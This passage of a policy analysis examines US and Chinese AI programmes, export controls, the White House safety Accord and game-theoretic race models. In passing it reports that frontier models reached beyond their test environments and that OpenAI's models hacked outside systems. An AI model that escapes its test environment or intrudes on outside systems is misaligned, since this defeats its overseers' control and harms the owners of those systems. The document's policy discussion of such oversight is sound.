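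This is fast work for a federal programme, but most of it concerns research inputs rather than results. The department describes its example projects in the future tense. One of them, GridFM 2.0, is supposed to simulate up to a billion electricity grid situations in 24 hours. The mission's goal is to double American scientific productivity within a decade, and one year is too short to judge whether it will succeed.

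*Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, from the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, argues that Washington is copying China by building a unified federal data set. That may be the intention, but connecting the government's data may be harder than buying a computer. CSIS found that even the Energy Department's laboratories operate on different networks, and that agencies struggle to share basic data because of legal limits, security rules and incompatible systems.

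### Compared with the Manhattan Project

The table puts the six questions about coordination to both American projects and to the original.

| Question | The Manhattan Project | Stargate | The Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The president: an atomic bomb | The owners: data centres for OpenAI | The energy secretary and the science adviser: 33 scientific challenges |
| Who pays? | The federal government, mostly without Congress knowing what for | Private and foreign investors, and lenders | Federal agencies, with money from Congress; partners add tools and computing |
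| Who controls the computing power? | No direct equivalent; the Army controlled the plants | The companies | The Energy Department controls its own supercomputers, and companies control theirs |
| Who directs the staff? | Groves, through the Army and contracts | The companies | The laboratories, universities and companies that employ them |
| Who decides on publication and sale? | The government | The companies, within export controls | Researchers and partners, under rules the department writes |
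| Who can stop the work? | The president, through the Army | The owners and lenders | The president or Congress can end the federal part |

Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project most in who owns the equipment and least in its goal. Groves had one goal, while Genesis began with 26 challenges and had 33 a year later, because participating agencies could propose their own. CSIS noted that the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health have overlapping but distinct goals, with no clear mechanism for choosing among them.

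Stargate has a budget on the scale of a wartime project, but the government doesn't command it. The government has some command over Genesis, whose budget is far smaller. Nobody runs the two together, and the energy secretary can't order Stargate to lend its chips to Genesis. Some Chinese scholars treat them as parts of one programme, which would look a lot like the Manhattan Project.

### Signs of disunity

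#### Companies that set their own pace

The leading companies disagree in public about how fast to go. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. On 29 September 2026, Amodei and the other company heads signed the White House Accord on AI safety. The same day, OpenAI launched many products meant to make AI more independent. During the event, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

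The Accord leaves the disagreement about speed unresolved, and it contains no common limit on training and no procedure for a pause. A company that wants to stop for safety reasons must decide alone, knowing that its competitors may continue. In a centrally run programme, a central authority would make that decision for all the companies.

#### Reversals on chips

American chip policy changed direction repeatedly in 2025. The Trump administration scrapped Biden's three-tier export rule, blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again, and by December had agreed to sales of the stronger H200. These changes look more like the result of disagreement among officials about what the controls are for than of a settled plan.

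#### Washington and the states

Trump wants one national set of AI rules, but the states keep writing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* recounts that technology companies were expecting an executive order against such laws that November, but Trump issued the Genesis order instead. In December he signed the order they had expected, which told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court because a president can't repeal them. Still, state legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in the next three months.

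#### Cuts to research

The White House has tried to cut the budget of the office that supports much of the president's Genesis programme, and Congress has resisted. The administration proposed a 14 per cent cut to the Energy Department's Office of Science for 2026, according to AIP's *The Week of June 9, 2025* (2025). *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Spending Bills for NSF, NASA, and DOE* (Dalal, 2026) reports that Congress largely rejected the administration's science cuts. The White House then asked for a 15 per cent cut for 2027, and the House of Representatives responded with a bill that would raise the office's budget by 1 per cent. The bill would also increase spending on AI and quantum research in support of Genesis, according to AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026).

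The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, has fared worse. It withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). AIP reported that a House bill would cut the foundation's budget by $1.75 billion, to $7 billion. Senators proposed a modest increase, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026).

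*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the day the government announced its $5 billion for AI in science, its senior science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. Washington may be concentrating its funding by moving money from other research into AI, though Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that the department is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Even a deliberate shift towards AI would weaken the universities that train the researchers Genesis needs.

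#### Anthropic and the government

Anthropic's dealings with the US government show how little federal agencies coordinate. The company was among the partners announced for Genesis in November 2025. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk for refusing some military uses of its models, and in June the Commerce Department temporarily put controls on its newest models. In September Amodei signed the Accord at the White House.

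These episodes are also evidence of state power, because the government hurt a major company that had refused it something. But the Pentagon needed Anthropic's consent for the uses it wanted and did not get it. Unlike anyone in the Manhattan Project, Anthropic could refuse particular uses of its technology and still sell it to others.

### Where coordination is real

The export controls are the government's strongest power over the industry. Nvidia has to obey the current rules, however often they change, and a company that breaks them risks heavy fines and criminal charges. The controls also reach beyond American companies, as when Washington pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft budget, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would give the bureau that enforces the controls $414.2 million. In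 June 2026 the Commerce Department showed in Anthropic's case that it can apply controls to models as well as chips.

The armed forces have become a regular customer of American AI companies. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These are small sums for the companies, but the government can set conditions on the AI it buys. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* points out that Trump's AI Action Plan uses federal purchasing to keep models free of what the administration considers "ideological bias". Chinese regulators also check models for political content, but they do so before public release, and companies can't avoid the check by declining government contracts.

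Washington also helps with land and power. In his last week in office, Biden ordered agencies to make federal land available for data centres. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with one meant to speed up environmental reviews. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. These measures remove obstacles for companies that already want to build, so they are weaker evidence of coordination than orders that companies would rather refuse.

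In a few cases the federal government has gone further. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. The Action Plan also calls for the government to arrange packages of American chips, models and software for friendly countries, with support from a federal development bank. Just Security calls this a significant change from the Biden administration, which had largely left companies to promote their own products. If a Chinese ministry did either of these things, American officials would probably cite it as state direction of the private sector.

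### The White House Accord

The closest the government has come to organising the frontier companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, so the document is not an agreement to build ASI. A reader abroad who knows the term's usual meaning could easily think it is.

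The companies agreed on four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls to monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee all of this and make sure that problems get fixed.

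The immediate reason was a series of accidents, not anything China had done. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). In October the group told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force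 starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

In December the task force and the companies agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By December SpaceX had replaced xAI, Musk's AI business, as a signatory.

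#### What is binding

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means that it is not legally binding. It sits alongside several measures that are.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Anyone who sells the listed technology | Fines and criminal penalties |
| State AI laws | Companies that do business in the state | State enforcement, unless a court or Congress overrides the law |
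| Defence contracts | The companies that sign them | Contract law and the loss of future business |
| The Genesis order | Federal agencies, within the law and their budgets | The president's authority over officials |
| The White House Accord and its deadlines | Nobody, in law | Publicity and the president's displeasure |

A president's displeasure may matter a good deal to companies. One that needs export licences, building permits and defence contracts has reason to go along with a president's voluntary request, just as a Chinese company has reason to go along with a ministry's "guidance". Still, Microsoft and Amazon, two of the four largest spenders on AI, are not among the signatories.

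The Accord's supporters disagree about how much it settles. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord leaves open the possibility of later laws. If Congress made the four layers compulsory, safety checks would be more coordinated, but the government would still not choose what the companies build.

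### Taking the White House at its word

An analyst in Beijing who followed these events in the American press could reasonably conclude that the United States was mobilising. The president compared one programme to the Manhattan Project and announced a $500 billion data-centre venture from the White House. He put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", and then got six rival companies to accept a common timetable. Many of these companies are also Genesis partners and Pentagon suppliers.

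The analyst also mostly sees the most coordinated part of American policy. Chinese companies deal with the American government mainly through export controls, which are binding and reach as far as the Netherlands. They don't deal with the House committee that rescued the Office of Science or the 45 state legislatures writing AI bills. Americans have a similar problem with China, since they notice Beijing most when it stops things.

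Whether the analyst is wrong depends on exactly what they believe. A government's description of its own programme is fairly good evidence of what it intends. Anyone who read the Genesis order and concluded that Washington wanted a large national effort was right.

The Genesis Mission order is poor evidence of achievements. It compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project only in "urgency and ambition", but members of the administration were soon comparing the two in scale, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. Anyone who believed them about scale was wrong and could have known it at the time, because the order also contains clauses about available funds, and the budget fights are public. The misperception is forgivable, and the White House deserves much of the blame. It should be easier to correct than the belief in a missile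 gap, which took a spy satellite to disprove.

American readers of Chinese plans need the same caution, and don't always show it. CSIS describes in detail how American agencies fail to share data and how past attempts to coordinate research have struggled. But it accepts Beijing's picture of the Chinese system when it asks whether American pluralism can achieve "what China's centralized system does through command". Just Security is more careful, and notes that Beijing's directives can spread quickly but that provinces and companies tend to follow through on them unevenly.

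## Whether the beliefs feed on each other

American suspicion of Chinese technology helped bring about the export controls of October 2022, and the controls gave China a stronger reason to build its own chips. To that extent, each country's beliefs reinforce the other's. But China had already been working on its own chips for years, and the American suspicion was not clearly mistaken. As far as outsiders can tell, neither government has responded to the other with a crash programme for AGI.

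### The security dilemma and the spiral

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, explains the competition over AI as a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself endangers another. If the United States built an AI system that finds security flaws in its own power grid, the same system could find flaws in China's. Chinese officials could see roughly what the system does but not what the Americans intend, so they might build one too. That would give the Americans a new reason to worry, even though neither side had misjudged anything.

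In the spiral model, each side also misjudges how the other sees it. Officials know that their own measures are defensive and assume that the other government knows this too. When that government arms in response, they don't realise that they prompted it, so they take it as proof of hostility and arm further.

Jervis contrasted this spiral model with the deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and takes restraint for weakness. Reassurance is the right policy in the first model and firmness in the second, but the two look much the same in the early stages because in both a government sees its rival building up.

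Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they would planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Satellite photographs settled the argument about the missile gap, but they can't show what an unreleased model can do.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that policymakers are less likely to go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence because they have no experience of it and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. They wrote this about a month before *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion.

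### When a wrong guess starts a race

Suppose two governments must each choose between racing and holding back. The table gives one government's score for each outcome, and the other government's scores are the same from its own side. The numbers are illustrative.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This government holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This government races | 3 | 2 |

A government with these scores would prefer that neither country race, because racing is dangerous even for the winner. It would most fear holding back while the other country races.

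Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, holding back scores 4q. Racing scores 3q + 2(1 − q), which comes to q + 2. Holding back is the better choice only if

4q > q + 2, or q > 2/3.

If the true chance that the rival will hold back is 75 per cent, holding back scores 3 on average and racing scores 2.75, so the government should hold back. But if its officials think the chance is 50 per cent, they will expect 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, and they will race. The rival will then race too, because it would score 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both governments end up with 2 when they could have had 4, and the officials who raced first will probably think the rival's response proves them right.

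This only happens to governments that prefer mutual restraint to winning. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the opposing view in a similar table, where racing alone scores 4, mutual restraint scores 3, and the other two scores are unchanged. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so correcting a government's beliefs about its rival would not stop it from racing. It isn't obvious which table describes Washington or Beijing. The American AI Action Plan opens with a line about a race for global dominance and reads more like the second.

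Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the second table makes winning look too attractive. A lead may not last, because rivals can steal a model or train their own on its answers, and a country that rushes may lose control of what it builds. So they lower the scores to 3 for racing alone and 1 when both race. As they say, racing is then no longer strictly better in every case. But holding back only ties with racing if the rival is certain to hold back too. If there is any doubt, racing is still the better choice.

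Their case therefore depends instead on a government's choice affecting what its rival does. In the first table, suppose the rival holds back 60 per cent of the time if this government holds back, but only 30 per cent of the time if it races. Holding back then scores 2.4 and racing scores 2.3, so holding back is the better choice even though 60 per cent is below the two-thirds the simple calculation required.

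They expect this effect because a government that races may convince its rival that it must race too, or that mutual restraint is hopeless. AGI racing could then become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". They are more confident that racing changes how the rival sees its interests than that it changes the interests themselves.

Someone could accept all this and still want to race. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes the thesis that a crash effort would be America's best chance of making its values prevail, even if China responded with sabotage, a similar project or, in an extreme case, a pre-emptive strike. People who hold this view already understand that racing could start a spiral, but they think the prize is worth it.

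### How a small exaggeration grows

Governments seldom make a single choice between racing and holding back. They set budgets every year, partly by looking at what the other side seems to be doing. Suppose that

effort = 10 + 0.5 × m × the rival's effort.

Each country would make an effort of 10 if it had no rival, and it adds half of what it believes the rival is doing. The factor m is the overestimate, so m = 1 means that officials see the rival accurately and m = 1.4 means that they overestimate it by 40 per cent. These numbers are also invented. If both countries have the same m, and m is below 2, their efforts settle at

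10 ÷ (1 − 0.5m).

| | m = 1 | m = 1.4 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After one round | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| After two rounds | 17.5 | 21.9 | 30 |
| After three rounds | 18.8 | 25.3 | 40 |
| Settles at | 20 | 33.3 | No limit |

Even with accurate beliefs, the two countries react to each other, and each ends up making twice the effort it would make alone. If each overestimates the other's effort by 40 per cent, its own effort rises by a further 67 per cent, because it is reacting to the other's exaggerated reaction. If each believes the other's effort is double its true level (m = 2), every round adds another 10 units of effort without limit, although a real country would eventually run out of money or chips.

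One country's mistake can affect both. If the United States overestimates China by 40 per cent and China sees the United States accurately, American effort settles at 26.2 and Chinese effort at 23.1. China does more than it otherwise would, despite its accurate view, because the extra American effort is real. Underestimates lower effort. If each country sees only 60 per cent of the other's effort, both settle at 14.3.

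All this assumes that a country speeds up when its rival does. A discouraged country might slow down instead. Suppose the United States follows the same rule as before, but Chinese effort is

30 − 0.5 × m × American effort.

| | American effort | Chinese effort |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 20 | 20 |
| m = 1.4 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| m = 2 | 20 | 10 |

With accurate beliefs, both countries make an effort of 20, as before. But now exaggeration leaves the American effort about the same and reduces the Chinese one. If China reacted this way, the White House would have good reason to keep comparing its programmes to the Manhattan Project. Browne's suggestion that Beijing wants to look invincible so that Western countries give up on manufacturing assumes that the West reacts this way.

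In late 2024 the pseudonymous writer Gwern described China as a third kind of rival, one that hardly reacts. In Gwern's account, relayed in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, China has no Manhattan Project and isn't racing, but will let the Americans spend their money on AGI, then copy the results and deploy them more cheaply.

Gwern was drawing on what the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu had said after a visit to China. A reply to *Gwern on creating your own AI race* quotes Hsu at length, and his emphasis is rather different from Gwern's. Hsu did find "quiet confidence", but attributed it partly to national plans for data centres, electricity and home-made chips. Gwern took that confidence for something close to apathy. So the same conversations have led to two pictures of China, as a rival that barely reacts and as one that is already busy.

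### The export controls

#### What American officials believed

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. It gave military reasons, saying that the Chinese armed forces had used supercomputers to improve the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to analyse battlefield effects. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the next month that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". In April 2023 Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, denied that the controls were meant to stifle China's economic modernisation.

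Many outsiders didn't believe this was the whole explanation. Kot quotes the analyst Gregory Allen, who thought the controls would "choke off China's access to the future of AI", and another who thought the economic damage far exceeded the military concerns Washington had cited.

Officials gave reporters a broader reason in private. Transformer describes a strategy of doing everything possible to stop China from reaching AGI first, with chips as the chokepoint. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that the Biden administration had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

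A general fear of losing a race to AGI explains the later tightening of the controls better than it explains the original decision, because the worry that Transformer describes began with ChatGPT, which came out seven weeks after the controls. Some of the people behind the controls, including Jason Matheny, had been thinking about advanced AI for years, though.

Hsu blames the policy on a wrong estimate of how soon AGI would arrive. If that is right, officials misjudged the technology, not China, and the policy isn't evidence that the two countries overestimate each other.

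The belief about China that mattered most in 2022 seems to have been an older one, that US officials could not reliably tell a civilian buyer from a military one. Since the 1990s, the United States had approved exports for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese armed forces. That policy works only if officials can tell the two apart. Kot finds that they gradually lost confidence that they could, as Xi's policies drew companies and the armed forces closer together, and that they eventually restricted exports to the whole country. This is good evidence for premise 3, that beliefs change policy, because officials who thought a Chinese company could keep its chips from the army would have had less reason to restrict them all.

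The change of president in 2025 is another, rougher test. The Wire China noted that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor. If fear of Chinese AGI was behind the tighter controls, officials who did not share that fear should have loosened them, and they did in July and December 2025. But Nvidia wanted to sell the chips and the government wanted a share of the revenue, so the change in belief cannot fully explain the loosening.

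#### What China did

If the controls caused China's drive to make its own chips, the drive should have started after the controls did. The table lists the main steps on both sides.

| When | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | | Begins large state-led investment in chips and issues Made in China 2025 |
| May 2019 | Cuts Huawei off from the licensed version of Android | |
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and equipment for all of China | |
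| April 2025 | Blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 | Xi calls for the new whole-nation system in AI, with advanced chips a priority |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | |
| September 2025 | | Tells large companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| November 2025 | | Requires Chinese chips in data centres with state funding |
| December 2025 | Agrees to sales of the stronger H200 | |

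China's drive to make its own chips began about eight years before the US export controls, so the controls didn't start it. But they gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. Before 2022, a data-centre owner could buy the best foreign chips, and Beijing had to persuade it to accept worse Chinese ones for the good of the country. Afterwards, the best chips were no longer legally on sale, and Chinese suppliers that had struggled to find customers quickly found them.

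Hsu heard many people in China say that the controls had only helped Chinese companies, by causing "a coalescence of effort" among the firms that supply the chip industry. The people Hsu met included investors and technologists, who may have wanted to sound confident to an American visitor. But the basic claim is plausible, and there are small examples of it. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a test that researchers in Shenzhen built to help AI write better kernels for Huawei's chips. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. Chinese researchers would have had much less reason to build the test if they had free access to Nvidia's chips and its mature software.

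In Shanghai in 2026, Graylin and colleagues saw an industry adapting to the chip shortage in ways they call "increasingly durable". Some of these adaptations respond directly to the American controls. Others work around the shortage by pursuing other kinds of progress, an interest Brookings attributes both to the constraints on the industry and to Beijing's own priorities. A country that responds to a chip shortage by putting modest models into more factories is in a somewhat different race.

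The second half of 2025 fits poorly with a tit-for-tat explanation. Washington loosened its chip export controls in July, and Beijing responded by telling companies not to buy the newly permitted chips.

One possible reason is that Chinese officials no longer trusted the United States to keep supplying chips. Washington had reversed itself on the H20 within months and could do so again. Some of the Americans who favoured the sales also said they wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips, which would not reassure a government that wants to be independent. If Chinese officials reasoned this way, the controls had strengthened a belief that a friendlier policy could not easily undo. Premise 4 requires beliefs of this kind, and they make spirals hard to stop.

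But Beijing may have wanted customers for Huawei. It had spent more than a decade building up a chip industry and would have had reason to protect it from Nvidia, whatever it believed about American intentions. Both motives probably played a part, and the order of events doesn't show how much each one mattered.

#### What Washington made of it

A full spiral would require the Chinese response to strengthen American beliefs in turn, and there is some evidence that it has. The congressional commission that proposed an AGI crash programme in 2024 cited Chinese state investment in chips to show how determined Beijing was. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that after DeepSeek released R1, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment".

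In the summer of 2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that recent Chinese advances risked alarming Washington again. The same issue reported that the Senate was expected to put three bills on chip controls into its annual defence bill. The timing suggests a link, but bills take months to write and negotiate, and the sponsors may have wanted these before they had heard of K3.

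Chinese chipmaking also shows how a spiral can make a belief more accurate. If the controls pushed Chinese chip companies to work together under Huawei and the state, then an American official who now calls that effort centrally coordinated is right, and may have helped make it so. Premise 4 would then be true for chips, but the truer it became, the weaker the case would be for premise 2, that the beliefs exceed the facts.

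### Chinese lessons from American programmes

Researchers in Beijing have studied American AI programmes closely. In March 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues analysed the 26 scientific challenges that the US Energy Department had chosen for the Genesis Mission, in *对美国创世纪计划26个挑战的关键问题及AI解决方案的分析*. They work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, mostly in its library and information centre. For each challenge, they noted the practical need, the scientific difficulty, the key questions, where to concentrate effort, how AI was supposed to help and which techniques it would use. They then sorted the challenges into six fields and drew lessons for China's national strategy on AI for science.

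This was the second time in a year that researchers at the Academy had drawn advice for Beijing from an American programme. The first was the paper that credited Stargate with a congressional commission's proposals. Such studies show that Chinese officials receive advice that draws on American policy, but not that anybody followed the advice or became more afraid because of it. Science librarians routinely read competitors' published research plans, and American analysts do the same with Chinese plans.

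A careful study of this kind might even reduce misperception. Someone who has read through 26 problems, from nuclear fusion to biotechnology, is less likely than a reader of headlines to think that Genesis has one overriding goal like the Manhattan Project. It would be much better evidence of a spiral if a Chinese ministry cited Genesis as its reason for starting a programme or increasing a budget.

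### What people in China told Benjamin Todd

Benjamin Todd, a writer who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China and asked people there what would make their country race to AGI. Todd described the conversations in a post called "Why a US AI 'Manhattan Project' could backfire". Todd thought China had plenty of competence in AI but lacked the money and the will for such a race.

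Most of the people Todd asked didn't know what might make China take AI more seriously. One suggestion was that a high-profile AI project led by the US government would do it fastest, especially if its declared goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could easily be self-defeating, and that if the United States wanted to stay ahead, it would do better to keep quiet and hope that nothing changed. If it launched such a project anyway, it would need much stricter export restrictions, which would presumably give Beijing something else to react to.

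This is the closest thing to direct testimony on how a crash programme would look from China, but it is only a guess about how other people would behave, and most of the people Todd spoke to declined to guess.

The White House has since come fairly close to trying the experiment with Stargate, the AI Action Plan and Genesis. Beijing has meanwhile tightened its control over Chinese AI companies, but there is still no visible sign of a Chinese national project to build AGI.

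That counts somewhat against the prediction. But neither Stargate nor Genesis is a state project to build AGI, and one with $100 billion a year in funding might get a very different response. A secret Chinese project is also possible, since outsiders took most of a year to learn about the chip-making machine in Shenzhen.

The clearest Chinese reaction on record is still the complaint in Shanghai that the Action Plan had undercut people who wanted safety guardrails. If that complaint is typical, American rhetoric may weaken the people in China who argue for caution, well before anyone starts a crash programme.

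### An experiment on the American public

An experiment published in 2019 tested whether warnings about an arms race change people's minds. It surveyed ordinary Americans rather than officials, years before ChatGPT, so it is now mostly of historical interest. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the wording and results.

Everyone in the experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. One group read nothing more. Each of the other groups also read a short news article, and the researchers decided at random who read which:

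- In the first, a senior National Security Council official said that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- The second warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

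On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. Their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), and 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. Only the article with Musk's warning clearly changed the answers. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, and people who read it were also more likely to see the two policies as alternatives.

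The article quoting Hawking made the same point about war but changed very little, so the effect may have depended on the speaker or the exact wording. The call to outspend China also changed very little. But the experiment couldn't measure the effect of hearing about an arms race, because even the people who read no article had just been told that such a race was beginning.

Another part of the survey asked people to rate one of the two countries in AI research, compared with other industrialised countries.

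| Rating | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the world | 10% | 7% |
| Above average | 36% | 45% |

Slightly more of the Americans surveyed put China in one of the top two categories than put the United States there, although one study at the time estimated China's AI capability at about half of America's. The researchers concluded that Americans underestimated both countries. They also warned that exaggerating China's capability could increase tensions, and said they planned to ask Chinese respondents about cooperation. Results from both countries would be very useful for judging whether each overestimates the other, which a survey of Americans can't show.

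### Other reasons to race

Both countries might be developing AI quickly for reasons that have little to do with what officials believe about each other.

#### Competition and growth

Companies are the most obvious reason. In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects that comparing AI to the bomb gives a sanitised picture of AI. He sees AI as new in that something with such large effects on world politics came out of private business, from the mixture of technology and commerce behind search engines and advertising.

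Google, Meta and OpenAI would be racing each other even if China had no AI industry. Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices in 2024 in response to DeepSeek's, not to anything in Washington. This competition explains the speed of AI development better than officials' beliefs do. It doesn't explain the export controls, which cost Nvidia sales and which Nvidia has fought. Lobbying connects commercial competition to officials' beliefs, since companies that want government help have an interest in making officials believe in a race. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the policy exaggerated foreign threats.

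Governments also want economic growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that "there is no GDP race", because a race needs a finishing line. A country that uses AI to make its factories more productive gains whether or not its rival does the same. In the second worked example, such a country would care mostly about its own 10 and much less about the rival. If the 0.5 in the formula were 0.1, an overestimate of 40 per cent would raise effort only from 11.1 to 11.6.

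A desire for economic growth seems a good explanation for AI Plus and for much of what Chinese local governments do. It explains the order to use Chinese chips less well, because a government that cared only about growth would let companies buy the best chips available.

#### Real conflicts of interest

The two countries also have serious disagreements that better information wouldn't resolve. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims the island. American officials don't want American chips to help design weapons that might be used against American forces. Each government wants other countries to build on its companies' technology. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, so a real conflict and a race could make each other worse even if neither country misread the other.

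But most of these conflicts are old. The United States and China were already at odds over Taiwan in the 1990s, when Washington's policy was to approve technology exports for civilian use. These conflicts explain why the two governments distrust each other, but not why Washington changed that policy when it did.

#### Technology with two uses

Kot argues that American officials found it increasingly hard to tell what Chinese companies would do with the technology. This difficulty depends partly on the technology itself, because the same chips can train a chatbot or simulate a missile. Kot thinks it also depends on how far private companies in the buyer's country are subordinate to the state, and how closely civilian and military industry are connected. A subordinate company will find it hard to refuse if officials want its chips for the army. In a closely connected economy, useful technology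 ends up in weapons without anyone having to give an order.

Officials who can't tell civilian from military use can be afraid without being wrong about anything. In the first worked example, a government started a race by mistake because it put the chance of restraint at 50 per cent when it was really 75 per cent. It would also have raced if it had no good way of finding out the real chance and 50 per cent was a fair summary of what it knew.

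Kot doesn't rule out error entirely, and describes the AI competition as partly a matter of "perception and misperception" of each country's ambition and ability to coordinate its resources. Kot acknowledges that the thesis studies only one case, American controls on China, and risks drawing too sharp a line between a free-market America and a state-run China. It also doesn't examine how the United States looks from Beijing. A Chinese official might ask how easily American companies could refuse the Pentagon, and Anthropic's case would support arguments on both sides.

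Kot's explanation fits the 2022 controls better than the idea that American officials imagined a Chinese master plan. It also fits what is known about Chinese companies, which mostly choose their own work but operate under a state that can stop almost anything they do. An American official could know exactly how loosely Beijing directs Alibaba's research and still block chip sales to Alibaba, out of concern that the company couldn't refuse the Chinese army.

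## Whether talks and better information can correct the beliefs

Outsiders can find out how much computing power a country has much more easily than who decides how to use it. But the beliefs most in need of correction are about who decides, and outsiders depend largely on governments and companies to explain that. Washington and Beijing began official talks on AI in 2026, but neither has used them, at least in public, to explain how its own programme works.

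Accurate information doesn't always change policy, either. Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap within about a year, but the Manhattan Project continued after captured papers showed that Germany had no atomic bomb.

### What outsiders can check

| Fact | How outsiders can check it | Question it helps to answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Sales figures, customs records, tests of the chips | Who controls the computing power? | How many chips smugglers bring in |
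| Data centres | Satellite photographs, building permits, company accounts | Who controls the computing power? Who pays? | What the owners use them for |
| Power use | Grid records, heat in infrared photographs | Who controls the computing power, and is it in use? | Whose work is running |
| Budgets | Published accounts, lists of grants | Who pays? | Military and some local spending |
| Published models | Anyone can test them | Who decides on publication and sale? | How good the unpublished models are |
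| Unreleased models | Leaks, spying or voluntary disclosure | Who decides on publication and sale? | Almost everything |
| Intentions | Inference from everything else | Who sets the goal? | Whether they will change |

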